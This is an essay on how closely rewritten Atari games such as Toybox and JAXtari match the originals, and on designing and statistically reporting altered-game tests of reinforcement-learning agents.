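How closely a rewritten game must match the original depends on what a researcher wants to conclude. If a researcher trains an agent on Toybox's Breakout, alters the wall and finds that the agent ignores tunnels, the finding holds for that agent even if the copy is poor. Extending the finding to DeepMind's agents, which trained in ALE, requires a copy close enough that agents learn the same habits in both versions. Testing an ALE agent directly in the rewritten game requires an even closer match, because the network then receives pictures slightly different from those it trained on. Toybox's developers wanted to test claims about ALE agents, so they needed at least a copy that produces the same habits.

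### Why exact copies are out of reach

Tosch and colleagues give three reasons why their games cannot match Atari's exactly. The original source code is not available. The games have no formal specifications, and some of the few informal descriptions contain mistakes (the Atari manual for Breakout mentions a row of bricks that isn't in the game). And it is extremely hard to work out a complicated program's rules just by watching it run.

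Programmers can partly work around the missing source code by disassembling the cartridge's machine code, which the emulator runs. This means translating it into readable instructions, without the original names and comments. *OCAtari* (2023), a paper on a tool that reads objects from the emulator's memory, reports that the developers of an earlier tool disassembled several games to find where they store each object's position. Not every game has a public disassembly, though. In October 2024, a hobbyist who collects disassemblies wrote in the forum thread *breakout disassembly* that they had never seen one for Breakout.

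Foley and colleagues write that Atari games depend so heavily on hardware and lookup tables that matching them bug for bug is nearly impossible. For example, in a pair of Amidar screenshots, the one from ALE is missing an enemy. The Atari could not draw every moving object in every frame, so the game leaves some out each time. These omissions probably make little difference to an agent, because the usual processing merges two successive frames and keeps the brighter value of each pixel.

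An exact copy is possible if the programmer copies the console instead of the game. Maier and colleagues did this twice, once in Julia and once in JAX, so they could check the two versions against each other and against an existing emulator. But the cartridge still determines how Amidar's enemies move, so a researcher who wants to change that still has to work with the same unlabelled machine code.

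### How Toybox's developers checked their games

In 2018 Foley and colleagues described the pictures from Toybox's Breakout and the original as nearly indistinguishable. For the 2019 paper the group also asked Atari enthusiasts to try a playable version, but did not treat their opinions as a measure of fidelity, reasoning that people and neural networks cope with different things. This caution was justified, as a DQN agent later lost more than two-thirds of its score when the shields in Space Invaders were moved by one pixel.

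The group first replayed a fixed sequence of joystick moves in both versions and compared the screens side by side. The paired screens come from the same point in the sequence for Breakout and Space Invaders, but not for Amidar, because of oddities at the start of ALE's version. Toybox's Breakout and Space Invaders include some randomness, so the same moves can lead to different screens even if every rule is right. Amidar has no randomness in either version, so the group could have reported how long the two games continued to match. It published only the screenshots and says that comparing frames is not a sufficient test.

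Tosch and colleagues mainly checked Toybox against ALE by comparing agents' scores. For each game, they used ten agents per training algorithm (A2C, ACKTR and PPO), each trained from a different seed for 50 million steps. They scored every agent over 30 plays and ranked the agents in each version. They report that the agents did about equally well in both versions and that the rankings were roughly the same.

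They note two exceptions. In Breakout, one ACKTR seed produced an agent that averaged below 2 points in every trial. In Space Invaders, the scores are not comparable because Toybox has only the first level, and later levels in ALE differ considerably from it. The group could not detect a level change in ALE, so it let the agents play on indefinitely in both versions. The score check therefore covers only two of the three games.

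Even for those two, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group set no limit in advance on how far apart the scores could be. It also says it tuned the games to make agents perform comparably, so similar scores aren't an independent test of the work.

The rankings add less evidence than you might expect from the number of agents. The group seems to have trained separate agents in each version, and agents trained from the same seed in ALE and Toybox have no particular relation to each other, so only the order of the three training methods could carry over. Three methods have six possible orders, so two unrelated games would agree on the order about one time in six.

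### How JAXtari's developers checked theirs

Delfosse and colleagues wanted agents to find the JAXtari version of a game about as easy or hard to learn as the original, which they call learning task parity. They did not aim for an exact copy of any game. They describe a four-stage check.

1. A language model reads the Farama Foundation's documentation and the original manuals, and writes a specification of the actions, the behaviour of each object, the scoring and the ways a game can end.
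2. Another language model compares the specification with the code. It looks for the code behind each rule, and for code that no rule explains.
3. People review the matched code. For any code without a documented rule, they play the original and the rewritten game side by side to see whether the original does the same thing.
4. The group trains PPO agents on both versions with the same settings and compares their learning curves.

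In Frostbite, the worked example, the player hops across moving ice floes to collect 15 blocks for an igloo. Pressing the fire button reverses the row of ice under the player and costs one block. The audit found code that makes reversals free once the igloo is complete, a rule that was not in the specification. A tester then confirmed that the original game works the same way.

The rule was already in the code, presumably because a programmer had noticed it in the original game. The audit can find a rule that is in only the documents or only the code, but it can't find a behaviour that is missing from both. For example, a programmer who relied on the published description of Amidar would make the enemies cross the board diagonally instead of following a stored table. An audit against the same description would miss the mistake, so someone would have to notice it while playing.

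The learning curves cover the 15 benchmark games, with three seeds per game and 10 million training steps. Delfosse and colleagues report that the curves in JAXtari and ALE rise similarly and end in the same order of magnitude. This is a loose standard, because a Breakout agent that scores 60 has removed only the lower part of the wall and one that scores 400 has nearly cleared it, yet the two scores are within a factor of ten. Amidar and Space Invaders are outside the benchmark, so neither has a published curve.

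The paper claims in one place that the four stages "guarantee" consistent behaviour, and elsewhere that small differences in timing, collisions, object behaviour and rare situations may remain. The more modest statement is the one to rely on. The paper also lists some differences that the group introduced deliberately:

- The original games draw random numbers from uninitialised memory and hardware counters, while JAXtari generates them from a key stored in the game state.
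- JAXtari tracks positions with decimal numbers, where the original hardware counts in small fixed steps.
- It leaves out the game modes and difficulty switches built into the cartridges.

How the games track positions could matter in Breakout, because rounding affects which paths a ball can take. An agent that relies on a repeating pattern of bounces might not find the same pattern in both versions.

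Delfosse and colleagues also state that agents do not transfer directly between simulators built by different people, because small differences in the code or the random numbers are enough to disrupt them. A researcher therefore can't test a published ALE agent in JAXtari and has to train a new one there, which limits what researchers can learn from JAXtari about agents that other groups have described.

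### What a stronger check would look like

Agents can score similarly without having learned the same habits. One Breakout agent might always dig a tunnel on the left and another in the centre, and both could average 400 points. To compare habits, a researcher could train ten agents in each version and count how often the ball hits each column of bricks. Agents trained from different seeds will differ anyway, so the researcher would need to check whether Toybox agents differ from ALE agents by more than ALE agents differ from one another.

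Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, describe a much stricter check. They had a coding agent rewrite five games and simulators to run faster, and tested each rewrite in stages, starting with its separate parts. Then they ran 100 episodes in both the original and the rewrite with the same random numbers and actions, and compared what the agent saw, the rewards and whether the episode had ended at every step. They also trained agents in each version and tested them in both, with ten seeds for each.

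They judged this last step with an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test can't show that two versions are the same, because it may miss a difference if the sample is too small. An equivalence test starts from a margin Δ, the largest difference the researcher is willing to ignore, and asks whether the data support

−Δ < (average score in the original − average score in the rewrite) < Δ

The table gives three of their five cases. HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot, and the Game Boy case compares two emulators that run Pokémon Red.

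| Case | Agents trained in | Score in the original | Score in the rewrite | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | original | 28.04 | 28.01 | 1.0 |
| Pong | rewrite | 28.22 | 28.23 | 1.0 |
| Game Boy emulator | original | 11.99 | 12.01 | 0.5 |
| Game Boy emulator | rewrite | 12.06 | 12.06 | 0.5 |
| HalfCheetah | original | 1,389 | 1,398 | 100 |
| HalfCheetah | rewrite | 1,133 | 1,026 | 100 |

Karten and colleagues report that every case passed. The Pong and Game Boy results are convincing, but the last row is not. The two averages there differ by 107, more than the margin of 100, so the test as they describe it could not have passed on these figures. Scores on HalfCheetah also varied between seeds, with standard deviations of about 500 to 640.

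*UniLab* (2026), which describes a system for training robots in simulation, has a similar two-way test between two physics simulators. It measures success rate and error in the robot's joint positions as well as reward, which is useful because two agents can earn the same reward by moving in different ways.

Toybox and JAXtari could adopt part of this approach. Karten and colleagues gave the coding agent the source code of the program to be copied, so it could test separate parts. On HalfCheetah, the agent had not produced a correct rewrite after 42 attempts when it compared only whole episodes, but it produced one in 5 attempts when it also tested the parts. An Atari programmer has no labelled parts to compare. The random numbers are also hard to match, though the step-by-step comparison would work in a game without randomness, such as Amidar.

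Swapping agents between ALE and a rewrite is easy, but the results are harder to interpret. If the agents keep their scores, the two versions are alike in the ways that matter for those agents. If they fail, the cause may be a difference in the rules or just a slight difference in colour. A researcher could get some idea of which by also swapping agents that receive objects' positions instead of pixels, since those agents never see the colours. Karten and colleagues add that weak agents can miss real differences because they never reach the situations where the two versions diverge. For example, an agent that never clears Breakout's first wall can't show whether the second one behaves correctly.

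A researcher could also compare the scores of random play in both versions, which takes less computation than any of these checks because it needs no training. Random moves did fairly well in Toybox's Space Invaders but score poorly in the original, so this comparison would have shown that the rewritten game was much easier, even though the missing levels ruled out comparing the trained agents.

For altered-game tests, the most relevant check is to make the same change in the original and the rewritten game and see whether agents respond in the same way. Editing the emulator's memory now makes this possible for some changes. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) removed all three shields from the original Space Invaders. PPO agents trained with shields averaged 724 points with them and 496 without. Agents trained without shields averaged 1,181, so the game had not become harder,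 and the first group had evidently learned something that depended on the shields. Tosch and colleagues' agent did not seem to change its preferred positions without shields, but they trained it in Toybox, so we can infer little from its behaviour about agents trained on the original game.

### From the original game to new ones

Researchers can alter Atari-style games in several ways, and they generally gain control over the game as they move away from the original.

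ALE runs the original game, so it is the right choice for measuring how well an agent plays that game. HackAtari also runs the original, but edits the console's memory during play. In Freeway, for example, ten bytes hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Memory edits can't change the rules and fixed layouts stored on the cartridge. They also have no effect where the game recalculates a value, as it does with one of the two bytes that hold the height of Pong's opponent. Delfosse and colleagues (2025) add that most HackAtari changes make a game simpler, because they alter or disable existing features. HackAtari is the best tool for testing whether an agent trained on the original game relies on a particular object, because the test doesn't need a rewritten game.

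Toybox and JAXtari replace the cartridge with code that researchers can read and change. Researchers can use them to study new rules and layouts, provided they train the agents in the rewritten game and limit their conclusions to that game.

Other researchers have deliberately given up close resemblance. *MinAtar* (Young and Tian, 2019) rebuilds five Atari games on a 10 by 10 grid. Agents receive object layers instead of pixels. Breakout has three rows of bricks, and its ball moves only diagonally. Space Invaders has no shields, because Young and Tian could not reproduce them faithfully on such a small grid. The player has one life in every game.

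In return, training takes little compute. Young and Tian ran 30 seeds for each agent and game, and note that researchers using ALE rarely run more than five. They could also try many settings for each learning method. MinAtar is meant for comparing such methods, and *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) used it to measure how much various extensions improve a DQN. According to *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023), researchers have found it good for reproducing ALE experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes.

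If a game on a 10 by 10 grid can reproduce comparisons between learning methods, then a similar ranking of methods in Toybox's fidelity check does not show that a rewritten game is a close copy. MinAtar's Breakout would be useless for most of the Toybox tests because its ball moves only diagonally, so it can't start at 72 angles or travel straight up a tunnel one square wide.

*Meta Arcade*, by Staley, Ashcraft and colleagues (2021) at Johns Hopkins University, does not copy particular Atari games at all. Its 24 arcade games, including one like Breakout, share the same objects, actions and scoring. A text file defines each game, much like Toybox's Config. The researcher can replace almost any number in the file with a range, from which the program draws a new value for every episode. The program can also change one game gradually into another. If the paddle is 20 pixels wide in one file and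 10 in the other, it would be 15 wide halfway through.

That makes Meta Arcade well suited to finding how much a game can differ from its training version before an agent fails, or to training an agent on many versions at once. It is less likely to give results that surprise its designers, because its games, unlike ALE's, were not made independently of researchers. Staley and colleagues trained PPO once on each game and adjusted several games in response, to get a reasonable range of difficulty. PPO learned 18 of the 24.

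| Tool | What a researcher can change | Question it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| ALE | starting moves, saved moments, built-in modes | How well does an agent play the original game? |
| HackAtari | values in the console's memory that the game does not recalculate | Does an agent trained on the original rely on this object? |
| Toybox, JAXtari | state, layout and rules | How does an agent trained on a near copy respond to a new rule or layout? |
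| MinAtar | small games in open Python code | Which learning method works better, and how reliably? |
| Meta Arcade | sizes, speeds, colours and objectives, as fixed values or ranges | How much change can an agent cope with, and does varied training help? |

### Changes that have no original to match

Some tests require changing the original game's rules. For example, making Amidar's enemies turn at random takes a new movement rule, even if the researcher imposes it by overwriting the emulator's memory at every frame.

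Such changes also have no original to match. A researcher can't check Toybox's chasing enemies against the original game, for example, because it has none. The researcher can only describe the new rule exactly and check that the rest of the game still matches.

Altered states can trigger parts of the program that normal play rarely uses. A fidelity check based on ordinary games would not reveal, for example, a mistake in how Toybox handles a ball that hits a single brick from above. Where the original game can represent the altered state, a researcher can check for such mistakes by setting up that state in both versions and playing the same moves. This should be possible for Breakout with one brick left, because the original must keep track of its bricks in memory. If the ball takes the same path in both versions, the researcher has some reason to trust Toybox's result for that brick. Checking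 a few more bricks would give some reason to trust the results for all 108.

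## What an altered-state test needs before its result can be trusted

A badly designed test would give an unclear answer even in a perfect copy of Breakout. Several experiments on altered games left their main question open because the researchers tested only one agent or had no other player to compare it with. A tester can avoid most of these problems by following six steps, illustrated here with the claim that agents watch Amidar's enemies.

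1. State a claim that could turn out to be false, and name the agents it covers. "The agent understands enemies" has no clear way to fail. "At a junction, the agent turns away from the nearest enemy more often than towards it" does.
2. Change one thing. Shift one enemy along its route, and leave the player, the other four enemies and the score alone.
3. Run the same agents in the unaltered game, from the same starting moment and for the same number of trials.
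4. Choose the measure, the time limit and the result that will count as failure before running anything.
5. Show that some player can do well in the altered game.
6. Train several agents from different seeds if the claim is about a training method and not one agent.

### Where the steps go wrong

A single named modification can change a game in two ways. In HackAtari's version of Bank Heist, according to Delfosse and colleagues, police cars chase the player constantly, but each successful robbery is also worth more. The first change lowers the score and the second raises it, so you can't tell from the total how well an agent coped with the police.

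Running the same agents in both versions of the game matters because agents trained in the same way can differ a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three agents score 800, 500 and 300 in the unaltered game and 700, 400 and 200 in the altered one. The difference between the averages, 533 and 433, is small compared with the spread between agents. But each agent lost exactly 100 points, and a tester who ran different agents in the two versions would probably have missed that.

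Small measurement choices can also create a result. When an agent in the Amidar score test died before step 1,000, Atrey and colleagues carried its last reward forward and set the saliency to zero for the remaining steps. An early death therefore lowered both numbers, which would produce some correlation between reward and saliency even if they were otherwise unrelated. This doesn't threaten their conclusion because the correlations were weak, but it would have been a serious problem if they had been strong.

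Choosing tests after seeing the results makes it hard to tell how common failures are. For their comparison with people, Delfosse and colleagues picked 15 changes that had lowered most agents' scores but that they didn't expect to lower people's scores much. The comparison shows only that such changes exist. Their test of about 30 changes across 17 games is better evidence of how common they are, though they had more than 200 changes to choose from.

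### How much scores vary when nothing changes

*Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) measured how much agents' scores vary in unaltered games. The researchers, who also built Toybox, trained agents with A2C, ACKTR and PPO on Beam Rider, Breakout, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They used ten seeds for each combination of algorithm and game, and each of the 150 trained agents then played 100 games. They left out DQN because it took too long to train.

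In Breakout, the scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first wall. The average was 209.3, with a standard error of 3.2. If that error comes from all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of the individual game scores was about 100 points (3.2 × √1,000).

In Q\*bert, the A2C agents' scores fell into two clusters. The average, 2,425, lay between them and was among the least common scores. Agents trained with the other two methods showed no such clusters, so the game itself probably didn't cause them. In Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only in the pooled scores of all ten agents, which suggests that different seeds produced agents that played differently. A researcher who trained one agent would have seen only one cluster.

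Clary and colleagues also warn against training several agents and reporting only the best. Suppose ten agents are equally good, each with a true average score of 400 and a standard deviation of 150 from game to game. If each plays ten games, the top scorer will average about 473 through luck alone, and if each plays 100, about 423. This bias grows with the number of agents and shrinks with the number of games. One remedy is to run the winner again and report only the new scores.

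The same reasoning applies to Toybox's Breakout tests, which measured 108 bricks separately. The fastest brick may rank first partly by luck, and 30 new trials on it would check this. Luck is less likely to explain a whole column of fast bricks.

### Thirty trials of one agent

The Breakout agent that Foley and colleagues trained for 50 million steps averaged 777 points, with a standard deviation of 154. Suppose the average comes from 30 trials. The standard error estimates how far this average would typically be from the agent's true average:

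154 ÷ √30 ≈ 28 points

The agent's true average therefore probably lies within about 57 points of 777. (A perfect game is only 87 points above the average, so many games must have ended near the maximum and some far below it. With scores this lopsided, the range is approximate.)

This calculation covers only one agent. Another agent trained in the same way from the next seed might average 800 or 300, and no number of games played by the first agent would reveal which. To estimate how well the training method does on average, a researcher has to include the variation between agents:

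standard error = √(B² ÷ m + W² ÷ (m × n))

Here m is the number of agents and n the number of games each one plays. W is the standard deviation between one agent's games, and B is the standard deviation between the agents' true averages. The table uses 154 for W and an invented value of 150 for B.

| Agents | Games each | Total games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 153 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 150 |
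| 10 | 3 | 30 | 55 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 48 |

Playing a hundred times as many games barely improves the estimate, while dividing the original 30 games among ten agents cuts the error by almost two-thirds. A researcher with only one agent can't calculate the error, because estimating B takes at least two. When Tosch and colleagues checked Toybox against ALE, one of their ACKTR agents averaged below 2 points in every Breakout trial. If they had trained only that agent, 30 trials would have given them a precise but misleading estimate of ACKTR's performance.

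In some games, a large number of trials can be misleading. The same group found that an agent's Amidar scores hardly varied from one play to the next, so 30 trials from one starting position may provide little more information than one.

Clary and colleagues recommend playing many games per agent, partly because this takes far less computing than training more agents. That is good advice for someone choosing one agent to use. One agent is also enough to disprove a claim that every agent trained by some method has a certain skill.

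### What the experiments used

The table lists the agents trained with each method and the games each agent played under each change. The last column gives any evidence that a player could do well in the altered game.

| Experiment | Agents per method | Games per agent and change | Evidence that good play was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansky and colleagues, Breakout variants | 5 (best 2 counted for A3C) | not given | the schema network's own scores |
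| Foley and colleagues, Breakout | 2, with different training lengths | 30 | none |
| Witty and colleagues, Amidar | 1 for each design | 675 human starts, otherwise not given | agents trained on each altered setup |
| Tosch and colleagues, Amidar, 16 combinations | 1 | 30 | none |
| Tosch and colleagues, Amidar ranking | 10 | not given | none |
| Tosch and colleagues, Space Invaders | 1 | not given | none |
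| Atrey and colleagues, Amidar score | 1 | 50 | none |
| Delfosse and colleagues, HackAtari | 3 | 30 | people, for 15 changes |

The best-known findings about tunnels, enemies and shields come from studies of one or two agents, so they support conclusions only about those agents. Beylier and colleagues, who recoloured Breakout's bricks, trained ten agents with each method, so their result supports a more general conclusion. The JAXtari group trained agents from three seeds and tested no human players.

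### A harder game or a failure to generalise

An agent's score can fall because the altered game is harder for any player, or because the agent can't apply what it learned, so the test needs a capable player's scores for comparison. Suppose an agent's score falls from 100 to 40. If a capable player's score falls from 100 to 45, the game has become harder and the agent has coped about as well as could be expected. If the capable player still scores 100, the agent has failed to generalise. A low score from a weak player doesn't show which explanation is right, because that player might score low even if the game were no harder.

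The comparison player can be a person, an agent trained on the altered game, or a short script that reads the game's variables. A tester can also choose a change that should make the game easier, as Delfosse and colleagues did when they removed enemies.

Witty and colleagues give a reason to judge changed rules separately from altered starting positions. An agent that starts in an altered position may later return to familiar ones, where its old policy works again, but if the rules have changed, that policy may never be right.

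### What people add

Only the HackAtari study, of the experiments in the table, measured how people play the altered games. Kansky and colleagues write that people have no trouble with variants of Breakout, but they didn't test anyone. The four people in Witty and colleagues' study only supplied starting positions. Foley and colleagues describe their agent's endless vertical volley as unlike human play, but they didn't record any human play for comparison.

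Even a good result can be hard to judge without scores from people or another strong player for comparison. The schema network scored 36 in standard Breakout and 21 in the Random Target variant. It may have played the variant worse, or the variant may offer fewer points in the time allowed. A few human games would have helped to show which.

The HackAtari study recruited people aged 18 to 73 online. Delfosse and colleagues avoided professional players because a professional may do well at any new game, which would reveal little about adapting to a change. Their paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another, with at least eight for each game. The human average for any one game therefore comes from about nine people, who vary as agents from different seeds do.

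People's scores can be ambiguous too. They fell in Ms. Pac-Man when the maze changed, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The players may have been tired, since most had already scored slightly lower on the first test than in practice. They may also have learned a safe route that didn't carry over to the new maze, which would be the same weakness the study found in agents.

### What the score leaves out

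After a change to the game, an agent can keep its score while playing differently, or lose points while playing the same way. In Tosch and colleagues' crowded Amidar test, for example, the score did not show that the agent was relying on its jumps.

Logs of an object's position, like those in the same group's Space Invaders test, show where an agent goes. They are most useful when the tester has predicted a difference at a particular place and moment. In the Amidar example, the tester would record every junction with an enemy nearby and count how often the agent turned each way. If the turns change with the enemy's new position but the score falls, the agent is responding to enemies and the lower score has another cause.

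Time to reach a goal is a good measure for claims about aiming, since an agent may eventually clear a brick by accident. The tester must also decide how to count trials in which the agent never reaches the goal. Suppose 12 trials out of 30 end with the brick removed, after a median of 60 steps, and the other 18 end with a lost ball. Reporting only the median of 60 makes the agent look quick because it leaves out the failures. It is better to report the 40 per cent success rate as well, and to count each failure as slower than any success. The median trial is then a failure, which describes this agent more fairly.

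### Reporting results across seeds

Recent studies have moved from reporting a single average to reporting an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, with a 95 per cent confidence interval. The HackAtari study of 2025 and the JAXtari paper of 2026 both do this, following methods that Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2021. To calculate the interval, a computer repeatedly draws a new sample from the results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the interquartile mean each time. The interval spans the middle 95 per cent of those means. The JAXtari paper uses a stratified version, in which the computer draws separately within each group of results, such as each game, so every game counts as much as it did in the original results.

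The interquartile mean is less affected by luck than an ordinary average, but it can hide the failures that an altered-state test is meant to find. If nine agents score 400 after a change and one scores 2, the ordinary mean is about 360 and the interquartile mean is 400. The tester should therefore also show each agent's result. Clary and colleagues similarly recommended in a workshop paper that researchers publish the full distribution of scores for a few seeds.

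With three seeds, a bootstrap confidence interval is also coarse, because drawing three agents from three with replacement gives only ten different combinations. The interval is more informative for an average over many Atari games, because each game adds its own combinations. Resampling individual episodes instead of agents treats every episode as an independent result, which usually makes the interval too narrow for a claim about the training method.

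Delfosse and colleagues cite their confidence intervals to argue that their limited number of runs is enough to show that the drops are consistent. Their argument is convincing for a collapse from thousands of points to zero, but not for smaller drops such as PPO's 18 per cent loss when the shields in Space Invaders moved.

The JAXtari scripts record the seed, the change and the score of every game, along with the software version. Other researchers who run these scripts can work out how much each agent's score fell, even if a paper reports only the average.
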